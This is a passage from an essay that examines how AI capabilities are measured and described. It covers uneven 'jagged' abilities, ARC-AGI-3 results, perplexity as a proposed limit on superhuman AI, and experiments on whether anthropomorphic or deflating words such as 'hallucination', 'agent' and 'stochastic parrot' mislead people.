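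A deeper objection is that the ten abilities come from studies of how test scores vary among people, and an AI model's abilities may divide up differently. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model is some evidence that they do. The list could still be a good description of what a well-educated adult can do, which is all the definition strictly requires, but it is less suitable for explaining why an AI model is good at one thing and bad at another.

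### Uneven abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-5's profile "jagged". In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that AI systems do extremely well on some problems and fail on others that seem similar. Researchers at Apple, for instance, found that models did much worse on simple word problems when irrelevant details were added. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190.

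Mitchell writes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, and that "this is not the case in the jagged landscape of AI". This seems to contradict the finding that tests correlate more strongly across models than across people. Some invented scores show how both can be true:

| | Algebra | Picture puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 50 |
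| Typical person | 60 | 60 |

The correlation across the three models is perfect. Anyone who has seen other models' scores can predict a new model's score on the puzzles from its score on algebra. But someone judging by how people perform would expect Model 3 to get about 90 on the puzzles, and would be badly wrong. Ilić and Gignac measured whether models that do better on one test also do better on most others, while Mitchell describes what happens when we judge a model by human standards. Benchmark averages also hide failures like the one with the kiwis, where a small change to a question makes a model get it wrong.

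"Jagged" compares a model's abilities with people's, so it doesn't necessarily describe a defect. A person who recognises hundreds of faces but can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their head would look jagged beside a computer. The important question is whether users can predict where a model will fail, as a lifetime of practice helps them do with people. Mitchell's examples come mostly from models that have since been surpassed. She argues that such failures have persisted as the systems have progressed, but researchers would need to check this on the models of late 2026.

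### A perfect score and a lower one

ARC-AGI-3, a test based on Chollet's approach, puts a system in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup.

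Both figures show very large progress in eight months. Which one better measures the model's intelligence depends on what the adaptation did. If it only presented the games in a form the model could read easily, or let the model keep its notes between moves, the standard score understates the model's intelligence. If it included hints about how to play such games, some of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the adaptation, and Chollet's definition would not count that part as the model's intelligence.

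The choice of setup also affects rankings. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. That put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same setup, though a headline comparing 100 with 79 would give the opposite impression. A fair comparison of the two models at their best would need a setup adapted for Fable as well.

Even then, the scores would not fully measure what Chollet means by intelligence. His definition accounts for everything a system has already practised, and a developer can train a model on thousands of similar games once a test is public. A high score shows that the model can now learn such games, but not how much experience it needed to gain that ability.

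### A yardstick for superhuman AI

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going beyond one. Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity.

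Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the researcher notes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then calculates

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is appealing because anyone can calculate it on new text without having to decide which answers are creative or sensible.

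Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Results from Burnell and colleagues support the first claim, although the models they studied are now very old. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on the language-modelling factor (−0.50), which consisted mostly of tests of text prediction. Measured by perplexity, the models would have appeared less capable after that training.

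Perplexity is also a strange way to measure how far a model exceeds people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI was already superhuman in 2020, when it still had trouble with school arithmetic. Companies could instead set the limit at a particular perplexity, without comparing models to people. That would not answer Kaplan's other objection, that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

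## Words that credit a system with too much

"Perplexity" ordinarily means puzzlement, but hardly anyone who hears that a model has a perplexity of 8 thinks the model is puzzled, because the number and the odd phrasing show that the word has a technical meaning. Other everyday words that AI researchers have borrowed lack such cues, and critics have complained for fifty years that these words make programs sound more capable than they are. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether readers believe what the words suggest.

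### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers name the parts of a program to remind themselves what each part is for. In 1976 Drew McDermott called names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what the programmer hopes the part will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* quotes his charge that a programmer who uses such names is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question".

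Suppose a program for booking train tickets has a part called UNDERSTAND, which finds two station names in whatever the customer types and passes them to a part called GOAL, which stores them. These labels make the program seem to understand what the customer wants. If the programmer applies McDermott's remedy and replaces these labels with symbols such as G0034, a reader can see only that one part finds two station names and the other stores them. If a customer types "I was going to York, but Leeds would be better", the program will book a ticket from York to Leeds.

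The remedy is a way of checking whether a claim rests on anything besides a name. It doesn't show that no program understands anything. A better program might cope with changes of mind, hints and jokes, and its programmer could cite that as evidence of understanding, whatever the part was called. The remedy is also impractical for everyday programming, since nobody could maintain a program made entirely of names like G0034.

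Nobody writes a part called UNDERSTAND for a language model, because training sets the model's parameters. People now tend to give hopeful names to techniques, such as "attention", or to product settings, such as "thinking". Mitchell objects even to "learning". People can usually apply what they learn elsewhere, so "machine learning" suggests that programs can too. In 2021 programs often couldn't, and a whole subfield, transfer learning, was working on the problem. Language models now transfer far more of what they have learned, but researchers had to test them to find that out.

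Mitchell also collects remarks from companies. An IBM executive said that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and David Silver of DeepMind said that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "thought it would win". Mitchell says such language can mislead the public and unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems, even if the makers mean it as shorthand and know that Watson doesn't read as a doctor does.

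Silver's remark is less misleading than the executive's. AlphaGo calculated its chances of winning, and Silver's phrase meant that this number had become high. It is much less clear what "read" meant. A doctor who has read a paper can answer questions about it, weigh it against other papers and notice that it is out of date, but we can't tell from the executive's remark which of these Watson could do.

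### Benchmark names as advertising

Researchers also give benchmarks hopeful names. Mitchell's examples include a question-answering test from Stanford and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. After programs beat the human scores, which usually came from online workers, one headline said that a Microsoft model had "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding".

McDermott's remedy works here too. A newspaper reporting that a model had outperformed humans on G0034 would have to explain what G0034 was, and the explanation would be much less exciting. For the Stanford questions, it would be that a program can answer most of them by picking out a phrase from a short passage of Wikipedia.

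A benchmark's name can work as an advertisement even if nobody intended it to. Benchmark developers attract more interest by naming a test after an important ability than by giving it a name that describes its questions. A company can then report its score truthfully and leave readers to conclude that its model has that ability.

Naming a test after its aim isn't always misleading. The driving test is named this way, and we have good reason to think that most people who pass it can drive. A benchmark's name needs similar evidence behind it, and many of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came without any.

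### Words with a second meaning in reserve

LaCroix and colleagues think that many AI terms mislead in a more systematic way. A word is polysemous if it has several related meanings, which is normal and usually harmless. They call it "strategic polysemy" when a term's familiar meaning makes a claim sound impressive, but the writer can fall back on a narrow technical meaning if anyone objects. Their name for the practice is "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". In the jingle fallacy, a reader confuses two meanings, and they add that the writer may benefit from the confusion and can deny having caused it.

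LaCroix and colleagues give "hallucination" as one of their main examples. In medicine, it means a vivid perception of something that isn't there. In AI, it now usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that nobody wrote. They object that language models have no perceptions to go wrong. The word may well lead readers to infer that a chatbot normally perceives the facts and has occasional lapses, though probably few think it literally sees things. The same process of predicting text produces both true and false references, which is why an invented one can look so convincing.

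LaCroix and colleagues trace "hallucination" to a 1982 report on automatic summarising, not to chatbot marketing. The report used the word for cases where a program completely misread a text and gave no sign of it. Image researchers later used it for outputs that were literally false but sometimes useful. A word for a fault seems an odd choice for an advertisement, but it can flatter a model by comparison, as in the 2025 headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans". Here "hallucinate" means making false statements, since healthy people rarely hallucinate in the medical sense.

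The term "hallucination" has also become hard to reject. Someone who says that language models don't hallucinate will seem to claim that they don't make things up. A critic who objects only to the word has to explain this at some length.

In ordinary speech, an "agent" acts on intentions and may be responsible for the results. In computer science, the word has long meant a system that selects actions in response to its inputs, so even a thermostat might count. Google describes AI agents as software that pursues goals for its users and has some autonomy to make decisions. If such a system orders the wrong goods, a reader may blame the agent rather than the company that made it or the person who used it. LaCroix and colleagues cite a headline about who is to blame when AI agents "screw up".

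Some argue that the newer word "agentic" means little more than a loop. A language model generates text, a program uses the text to operate a tool, and the process repeats until a stopping condition is met. This is a fair description of the machinery, but it leaves out how well a system pursues a goal. Two systems with the same loop may differ enormously in what they can do when their first plan fails. The word "agent" may accurately describe a system as pursuing goals while wrongly implying that it is responsible for what it does.

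The everyday and technical meanings of "introspection" are closer together. People introspect when they attend to their own thoughts and feelings. Under one influential technical definition, a model introspects if it gains knowledge from its internal states and not from its training data. Researchers test this by comparing what a model can report about itself with what a stronger model can work out from the first model's training data.

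Suppose a model predicts its own choices between pairs of holiday destinations correctly 70 per cent of the time, while a stronger model with access to the first model's training data is right only 60 per cent of the time. This would be some evidence that the first model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, which is an important part of what we mean by introspection. It would not show that the model feels anything, or that we should believe its explanation of why it refused a request. A reader who knows only that researchers have found "introspection" could easily infer both.

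LaCroix and colleagues go too far in the other direction in their glossary. They translate "introspection" as text about a model's internal states that the model produces without access to those states, which rules out by definition what the experiments are meant to test. Their entry for "hallucination" sounds literal but is wrong. It refers to output that diverges from the training distribution, but they explain elsewhere that a made-up citation is a likely sequence given that distribution.

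### Borrowed words

Scientists have long borrowed everyday words and given them narrower meanings. In physics, someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, however tired they get. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement "explication", and wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one but also exact, fruitful and simple.

Borrowing between fields can be fruitful. Psychologists' work on reward and learning influenced reinforcement learning algorithms, which then helped neuroscientists explain the activity of dopamine neurons as a signal of the difference between expected and actual reward. Researchers in these fields could use the word "reward" without thinking that a program and a brain were the same sort of thing.

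LaCroix and colleagues accept all this. They object to borrowed words when non-experts are likely to take them in their original sense and may act on the misunderstanding. They compare such words to "fitness" and "competition" in Darwin's theory, which people used to defend harmful social policies. They also argue that AI terms differ from ordinary technical terms because speakers exploit both meanings at once. This distinction seems reasonable, since physicists don't use the technical meaning of "work" to suggest the everyday one.

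The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a stronger defence of mental words. Someone playing against a chess computer can usually predict its next move much better by assuming that it knows the rules, wants to win and will pick a good move than by studying its program. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He thought that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way.

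If Dennett is right, replacing every mental word with a description of the mechanism could make people worse at predicting what a system will do. A chess computer's opponent can predict its moves more easily from "it wants to protect its queen" than from a page of calculations. But this justifies using a mental word only to the extent that the predictions people make from it come true. The opponent will often be right to expect the computer to defend its queen, but wrong to expect it to be embarrassed by a blunder. Similarly, if we call a language model an agent, we may be right to expect it to try another route when the first is blocked, and wrong to expect it to feel guilty about breaking a rule.

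### Can words be strategic if nobody planned it?

LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to mean that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward the words that cause it. They don't accuse everyone who says "hallucination" of lying. A striking word can help a researcher get published, a company raise money and a journalist attract readers. LaCroix and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Tully, Longoni and Appel that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, which gives companies a reason to leave it mysterious.

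We can fairly hold people responsible for misunderstandings they could have foreseen. A shop that keeps putting a sale price on the wrong shelf should fix the sign, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. But we wouldn't call the sign strategic without evidence that the shop left it there on purpose. Most readers will take "strategic" to imply a plan, and "glosslighting" to imply something like gaslighting. LaCroix and colleagues explain that neither word requires intent, so their terms have a striking everyday meaning and a technical one that is easier to defend.

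I would be more willing to call a word strategic if the same speaker used its broad meaning to attract attention and its narrow meaning to answer criticism. LaCroix and colleagues give many examples of words that could be used this way, but few of anyone doing so. One of the closest examples is Wei and colleagues' paper on chains of thought, because its title is bolder than its text.

Their case also depends on a claim that experiments can test. They write that when non-experts hear these words, a human-like interpretation is "virtually guaranteed".

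### Labels and beliefs about ability

The campaigners Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* that talking about generative AI as if it were human makes its harms worse. The experimental results so far are more complicated, partly because a label can raise or lower people's estimate of what a system can do without shifting their trust in the same direction.

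Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, gave each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked them to rate statements about it, such as whether it had great capabilities. On a five-point scale of competence, "artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44, a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations. "Computer" averaged 4.23, so a term didn't need to sound grand to be rated highly. People were also more inclined to attribute things like intentions and beliefs to "artificial intelligence" than to "computer" (2.39 against 1.65), though both averages were on the side of disagreement.

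The gap in competence is less worrying than it looks, because Langer and colleagues didn't describe a particular system and people rated whatever the term brought to mind. Artificial intelligence does have more uses than a statistical model, so saying that isn't over-attribution. People would be over-attributing if they expected too much of a particular system because of its name.

The same people compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, and here the label made no significant difference. Average ratings for the other nine terms were within 0.14 points of those for "artificial intelligence" on a five-point scale, where 3 meant as good as a human. Ratings differed far more by task, averaging about 3.8 for predicting the weather and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to think of the system simply as "not a human", whatever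 its label.

### Where a grander label lowered trust

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues gave 622 other people a short story about a decision at work. In one version, the decision-maker assigned a factory worker to check part of a machine. In the other, the decision-maker evaluated a call-centre worker from recordings of calls. The decision-maker was either a human manager or a system described by one of six labels, and people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to do the job well. The table also includes the competence ratings from the first experiment.

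| Label | Competence (1–5) | Trust to evaluate staff (1–7) | Trust to assign work (1–7) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer program | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |

People trusted "artificial intelligence" least and a "sophisticated statistical model" most for evaluating staff, with a gap of 1.19 points, or about one standard deviation. They also rated evaluation by "artificial intelligence" as less fair (3.00 against 4.05). For assigning work, they trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least.

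Across the six labels, competence has a rank correlation of −0.77 with trust in the system to evaluate staff and 0.89 with trust in it to assign work. Six labels are too few to establish a pattern, and different people took part in the two experiments. Still, the figures count against the idea that people simply trust a system more when its name sounds more capable. People may welcome a capable machine for scheduling maintenance but dislike one for reviewing performance.

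The trust question doesn't fully separate trust from ability. Participants rated how much they trusted the system to make a "good-quality" evaluation, so a low rating could mean they expected poor judgement or disliked the idea altogether. The label also made no significant difference on a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

A researcher's choice of label can change a study's conclusion. When the task was assigning work, people trusted a human manager significantly more than a system with any of four other labels, but not significantly more than a system called a "computer program" or a "robot".

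Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, measured what people did with advice as well as what they preferred. In their first study, 115 people chose between human advice and advice from systems with various names, for predicting stock prices and for judging romantic attraction. In the second, 568 people each saw one of several names and one task. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

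weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 100, receives the advice 140 and changes their guess to 110, the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice, on both kinds of task. How much people change their guesses is better evidence of reliance than their ratings of trust. But it isn't clear which name is grander, because "chatbot" suggests conversation, which is more human-like, while "algorithm" may suggest precision. Bad experiences with chatbots could also explain the preference.

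### Human-like descriptions

Changing a whole description might have more effect than changing a name. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between invented products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two language tutors. In each pair, the researchers randomly picked one product to describe in human-like language and described the other in plainer language. The human-like descriptions used verbs such as "know", "choose" or "tell", or biological terms such as "neurons".

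When people chose the product they would trust more for their own use, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times (51.0 per cent) and the plain one 2,441 times (49.0 per cent), which is not a significant difference (p = .14). If the choices were independent, the true share for human-like descriptions is probably between 49.6 and 52.4 per cent, so any overall preference is small. People also chose which product they thought would give better output. Inie and colleagues call this "general trust", but the question is about ability. The human-like share was 50.9 per cent, again not a significant difference.

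Some results did differ from an even split. In the first of two studies, 56.5 per cent of choices favoured recommendation systems and personal assistants described as thinking or knowing. The second study used that language for different products, and the share fell to 49.8 per cent. It described the recommendation systems and personal assistants in terms that made them sound independent, and people again preferred the human-like versions, by 55 to 45. The preference may therefore have had more to do with those products than with mental verbs. For the drones in the first study, 57 per cent of choices favoured the plain description. With so many comparisons, a few would reach significance by chance.

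People had to choose one product from each pair, even if they trusted neither. Several said they had picked the lesser of two evils, for instance because a hobby app could do less damage than a financial one. The results therefore show which description people preferred, but not how much they trusted the product.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, none with a background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either a human-like or a plainer version. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions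 about who is responsible for harm, whether humans will lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect. Here the factor is

P(results if the wording has no effect) / P(results if it has an effect)

A factor of 5 means that the results are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. Hou and colleagues treat anything above 3 as moderate evidence. When they combined the two technologies, the results for 12 of their 13 outcomes favoured no effect, with factors from 3.8 to 9.2, including 7.3 for how much responsibility people assigned to the AI system itself. This is evidence against the worry that describing a system as an agent quickly leads readers to blame it instead of its makers.

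The exception was the question of whether AI would be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years, for which the factor of 1.8 was inconclusive. Among people who read the human-like text about language models, the share who expected AI to match teachers rose from 30 to 34 per cent. The question deserves another study because it is one of the few about ability. But the result for the similar question about doctors favoured no effect, and one inconclusive result among 13 isn't surprising.

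A single reading session can change people's views of AI. One group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and their rating of its effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. Describing AI in human-like terms had no comparable effect. When the articles were about language models, the rating rose by 0.13 points with or without such terms.

The evidence against very small effects is weaker. To calculate the factors, the researchers had to assume a size for any effect, and they chose about an eighth of each scale. When they halved that size, the number of outcomes favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The outcomes that changed didn't favour an effect either, but were inconclusive between a tiny effect and none. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter if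 millions of people read such language for years.

Most participants had also encountered human-like language long before the experiment. About 89 per cent had used a chatbot, and even the reading test for the plainer text about language models included the phrase "in-depth reasoning process". The experiment therefore measured the effect of a few more pages of such language on people who were already used to it.

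None of these experiments tested whether someone who reads about "hallucination" expects a model's errors to be rare, or whether someone who reads about "introspection" believes a model's account of its own motives. Researchers could describe the same system to two groups, changing only the word, and ask both groups to predict what the system will do in particular cases. Comparing the predictions with the system's actual behavior would show whether the word misled people or helped them.

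## Words that deny a system too much

People who distrust flattering words for AI often use deflating ones instead. They say that a model only retrieves the capital of France rather than knowing it, or only predicts the next token rather than translating a letter. Such descriptions can be accurate but still mislead listeners into thinking that the model can't do what it has just done.

### The argument from process

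Many of these denials rest on the same argument:

1. People do X by process P.
2. The system does not use P.
3. So the system does not do X.

A system may be able to do a task without the process people use for it. People multiply large numbers by working through decimal digits, while computers usually multiply in binary. To conclude that a system can't do a task because it lacks a certain process, we also need the premise that nothing can do the task without that process. For some words, this premise is true by definition. A machine-knitted jumper isn't hand-knitted, however good it is. For words such as "translate" or "plan", the premise needs an argument.

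The claim about people is often doubtful too. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give the example of a model that multiplies using a stored table of answers. It could give the same products as people without using the algorithm that people use, but they add that people sometimes use a stored table as well. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than working it out. We still say that they can multiply, so looking up answers isn't enough to show that a model can't.

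A claim about how a language model works needs evidence from inside the model. Developers train these models by rewarding accurate text prediction, but we can't infer from this which method a model learns. A model could complete "212 + 345 =" by recalling a stored sum or by adding the numbers, and either method would improve its predictions.

### Two names for one performance

If you ask a student and a model which river runs through the capital of France, both will answer the Seine. An observer may say that the student knew the answer and the model retrieved it. Psychologists use "retrieval" for getting anything out of memory, so the student retrieved the answer too. An observer who concludes from the different words that the student has an ability the model lacks commits a jangle fallacy.

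There could still be a real difference between retrieving a word and knowing a fact. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France can use the fact, for instance to work out where most foreign embassies in France are. If a model could complete "The capital of France is" but failed whenever it had to use the fact, we would have good reason to say that it retrieved the word without knowing the fact.

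"Pattern matching" is harder to define because it fits almost anything. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) concede that if patterns can be at any level of abstraction, essentially everything they observed in language models counts as pattern matching. Much of what a doctor does when recognising measles would count too. The phrase denies a model an ability only if the speaker explains what kind of pattern the model is limited to.

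The primatologist Frans de Waal criticised a similar habit in the study of animals. He called the refusal to recognise humanlike traits in other species "anthropodenial", and mocked scientists who would describe two chimpanzees kissing as mouth-to-mouth contact. He argued that if closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably alike too. That argument doesn't carry over to language models, which share no ancestors with us and learned to write like people from human text. De Waal's warning about wording still applies, but a model's humanlike sentence is weaker evidence of a humanlike process than a chimpanzee's humanlike behaviour is.

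People also tend to stop applying a word to machines once a machine meets the standard for it, which AI researchers call the AI effect. Sometimes this is reasonable. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do little else. People learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence, so they were right to stop treating it as a sign of general intelligence. But it would be unfair to say that Deep Blue didn't really play chess. It is also unfair for critics to answer every success with a new objection that they would never have raised against a person.

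### When a failure has another cause

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student can do well on a test by cheating, or panic and do badly despite knowing the material. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in a 2020 article, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, because a machine's strange failure may come from a superficial obstacle rather than a lack of competence.

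In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily use the distinction between competence and performance to doubt a model's successes but hardly ever to doubt its failures. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, and they describe several other possible causes of failure.

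A model can do badly on a test because of how the researcher asks the question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. The researcher could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or could check which one the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank compared these methods in 2024 and found that models often did better when measured by probability. Saying which sentence is right is a separate skill from using grammar correctly, and many four-year-olds who speak grammatically couldn't answer the researcher's question.

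Unequal preparation can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. In one WinoGrande question, someone making lamps out of jars and glow sticks has to buy bigger jars because something is too big, and the model had to choose which item was too big. It preferred "jars" after a few rounds of processing and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Only the amount of processing changed, so the first answer didn't show that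 the model was unable to solve the problem.

Another process in the model can also interfere. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. They found that a network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered.

These are good reasons not to treat every failure as proof of a missing ability. But anyone can excuse any failure by suggesting an obstacle, and it can be hard to decide whether the excuse is fair. A dispute about analogies shows this difficulty. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked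 a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly.

Millière and Rathkopf think the need to keep count could explain the gap. They acknowledge that people have to keep count too, though people can look back at the alphabet as they go. A researcher could test the explanation by numbering the letters in the prompt. If the models' performance then recovers, counting was the obstacle, and if it doesn't, the case for a missing ability is stronger. Readers of "The Illusion of Thinking" disagreed over a similar question about incidental obstacles.

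### When a success comes from another method

Millière and Rathkopf use "mechanistic chauvinism" for the opposite case, where a critic dismisses a model's success because its method isn't the human one. Their example is a model that learns a general way to add that differs from ours. They argue that this model can add, because its method works on new sums, but that a model with a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. On this view, competence depends on how general and flexible a method is, not on how human it is.

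If someone defines reasoning as something only brains do, the claim that computers don't reason is true by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. One objection is that human thinking is the proper standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can start from human abilities without requiring every human feature.

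The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for defining an ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people do it. Human-centred assumptions can also hold research back. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) question the assumptions that models must reason in ordinary language and that researchers should test them on benchmarks made for people.

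A model that uses an unfamiliar method may fail where we don't expect it to. A driver who navigates by landmarks and one who follows a satnav may both arrive on time every day, but only the second will get lost when the satellite signal fails. A difference in method is therefore a good reason to look for cases where the model's method fails before deciding what the model can do.

### "Stochastic parrot"

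"Stochastic parrot", the best-known deflating phrase for language models, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Much of the paper is about the problems with ever larger models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from unchecked text. It also argues that a language model strings words together according to how they combine in its training text, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning.

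People now often use "stochastic parrot" for a broader claim, that models can learn only superficial regularities, such as which words tend to occur together. Zimmerman and colleagues call this the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis and tested it with invented languages. They described each language in plain English, without giving examples of correct output. The rules went against ordinary English, so a model that relied on familiar word sequences should have made mistakes.

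The tests used GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen. Llama had received no extra training to follow instructions. Qwen ran both with and without written "thinking", which made five settings in total. Each setting produced 50 outputs for each rule.

One set of tests used pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the first condition, the models wrote an ordinary story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table shows the median percentage of the stories' letter pairs that were rare ones, excluding text that wasn't part of the story.

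| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs listed only | Rare pairs required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen with thinking | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

The last two columns are very different, so what the prompt said about the letters affected the models' output. The columns would be similar if the models had merely echoed unusual text from the prompt. The exception was Llama, whose raw output contained almost no rare pairs even when the prompt required them.

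This is fairly weak evidence of abstraction, because a model could do well by recognising a request to use the list and then producing gibberish from it. The translation tests were much harder. In one, the models had to translate between two invented languages using about 15 rules. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language but the future tense in the second, where "-jx" marked the past. A model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. All the models' answers were closer to the correct ones than random strings were.

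A harder translation used mostly numbers and punctuation, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with thinking occasionally matched the answer key exactly.

Those matches are very hard to explain by familiar word sequences. To refute the strong hypothesis, Zimmerman and colleagues only needed to show that some models can sometimes follow such rules, and they did. AI's mathematical discoveries also suggest that the hypothesis is false. The low scores don't change that conclusion. Qwen did dramatically worse on the harder translation without thinking than with it, so its failures seem to have come partly from having to answer at once.

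But the experiments don't refute everything in the 2021 paper. Bender and colleagues treated meaning as a connection between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends. Translating one invented code into another requires a model to track relations between symbols, and someone could accept that models do this and still deny that they understand what a mother or a cat is. Zimmerman and colleagues say that their results aren't evidence of human-equivalent understanding. People who use "stochastic parrot" should say whether they mean that models don't track relations between symbols, which is now untenable, or that models don't understand what the symbols refer to, which is still debated.

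### Do models track what others believe?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. The usual test is a false-belief story, such as one in which Sally doesn't know that Anne has moved her marble. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski, who used forty newly written tasks and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories. In a standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that they expected chocolate.

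Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to how researchers define theory of mind. Some count a model as having it if the model gives the same answers as people. Others require the model to use the same computation as people. Some even require a particular kind of computation, which uses a theory of how minds cause actions to reason backwards from actions to beliefs. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead shows self-recognition by touching the dot. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that wouldn't show that children pass in the same way.

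Hu and colleagues suggest that most of the positive evidence concerns behaviour and most of the negative evidence concerns computation, so both sides could be right. This is only partly convincing. A wrong answer about a transparent bag is also a failure to behave as people do, so it counts against theory of mind in the result sense too.

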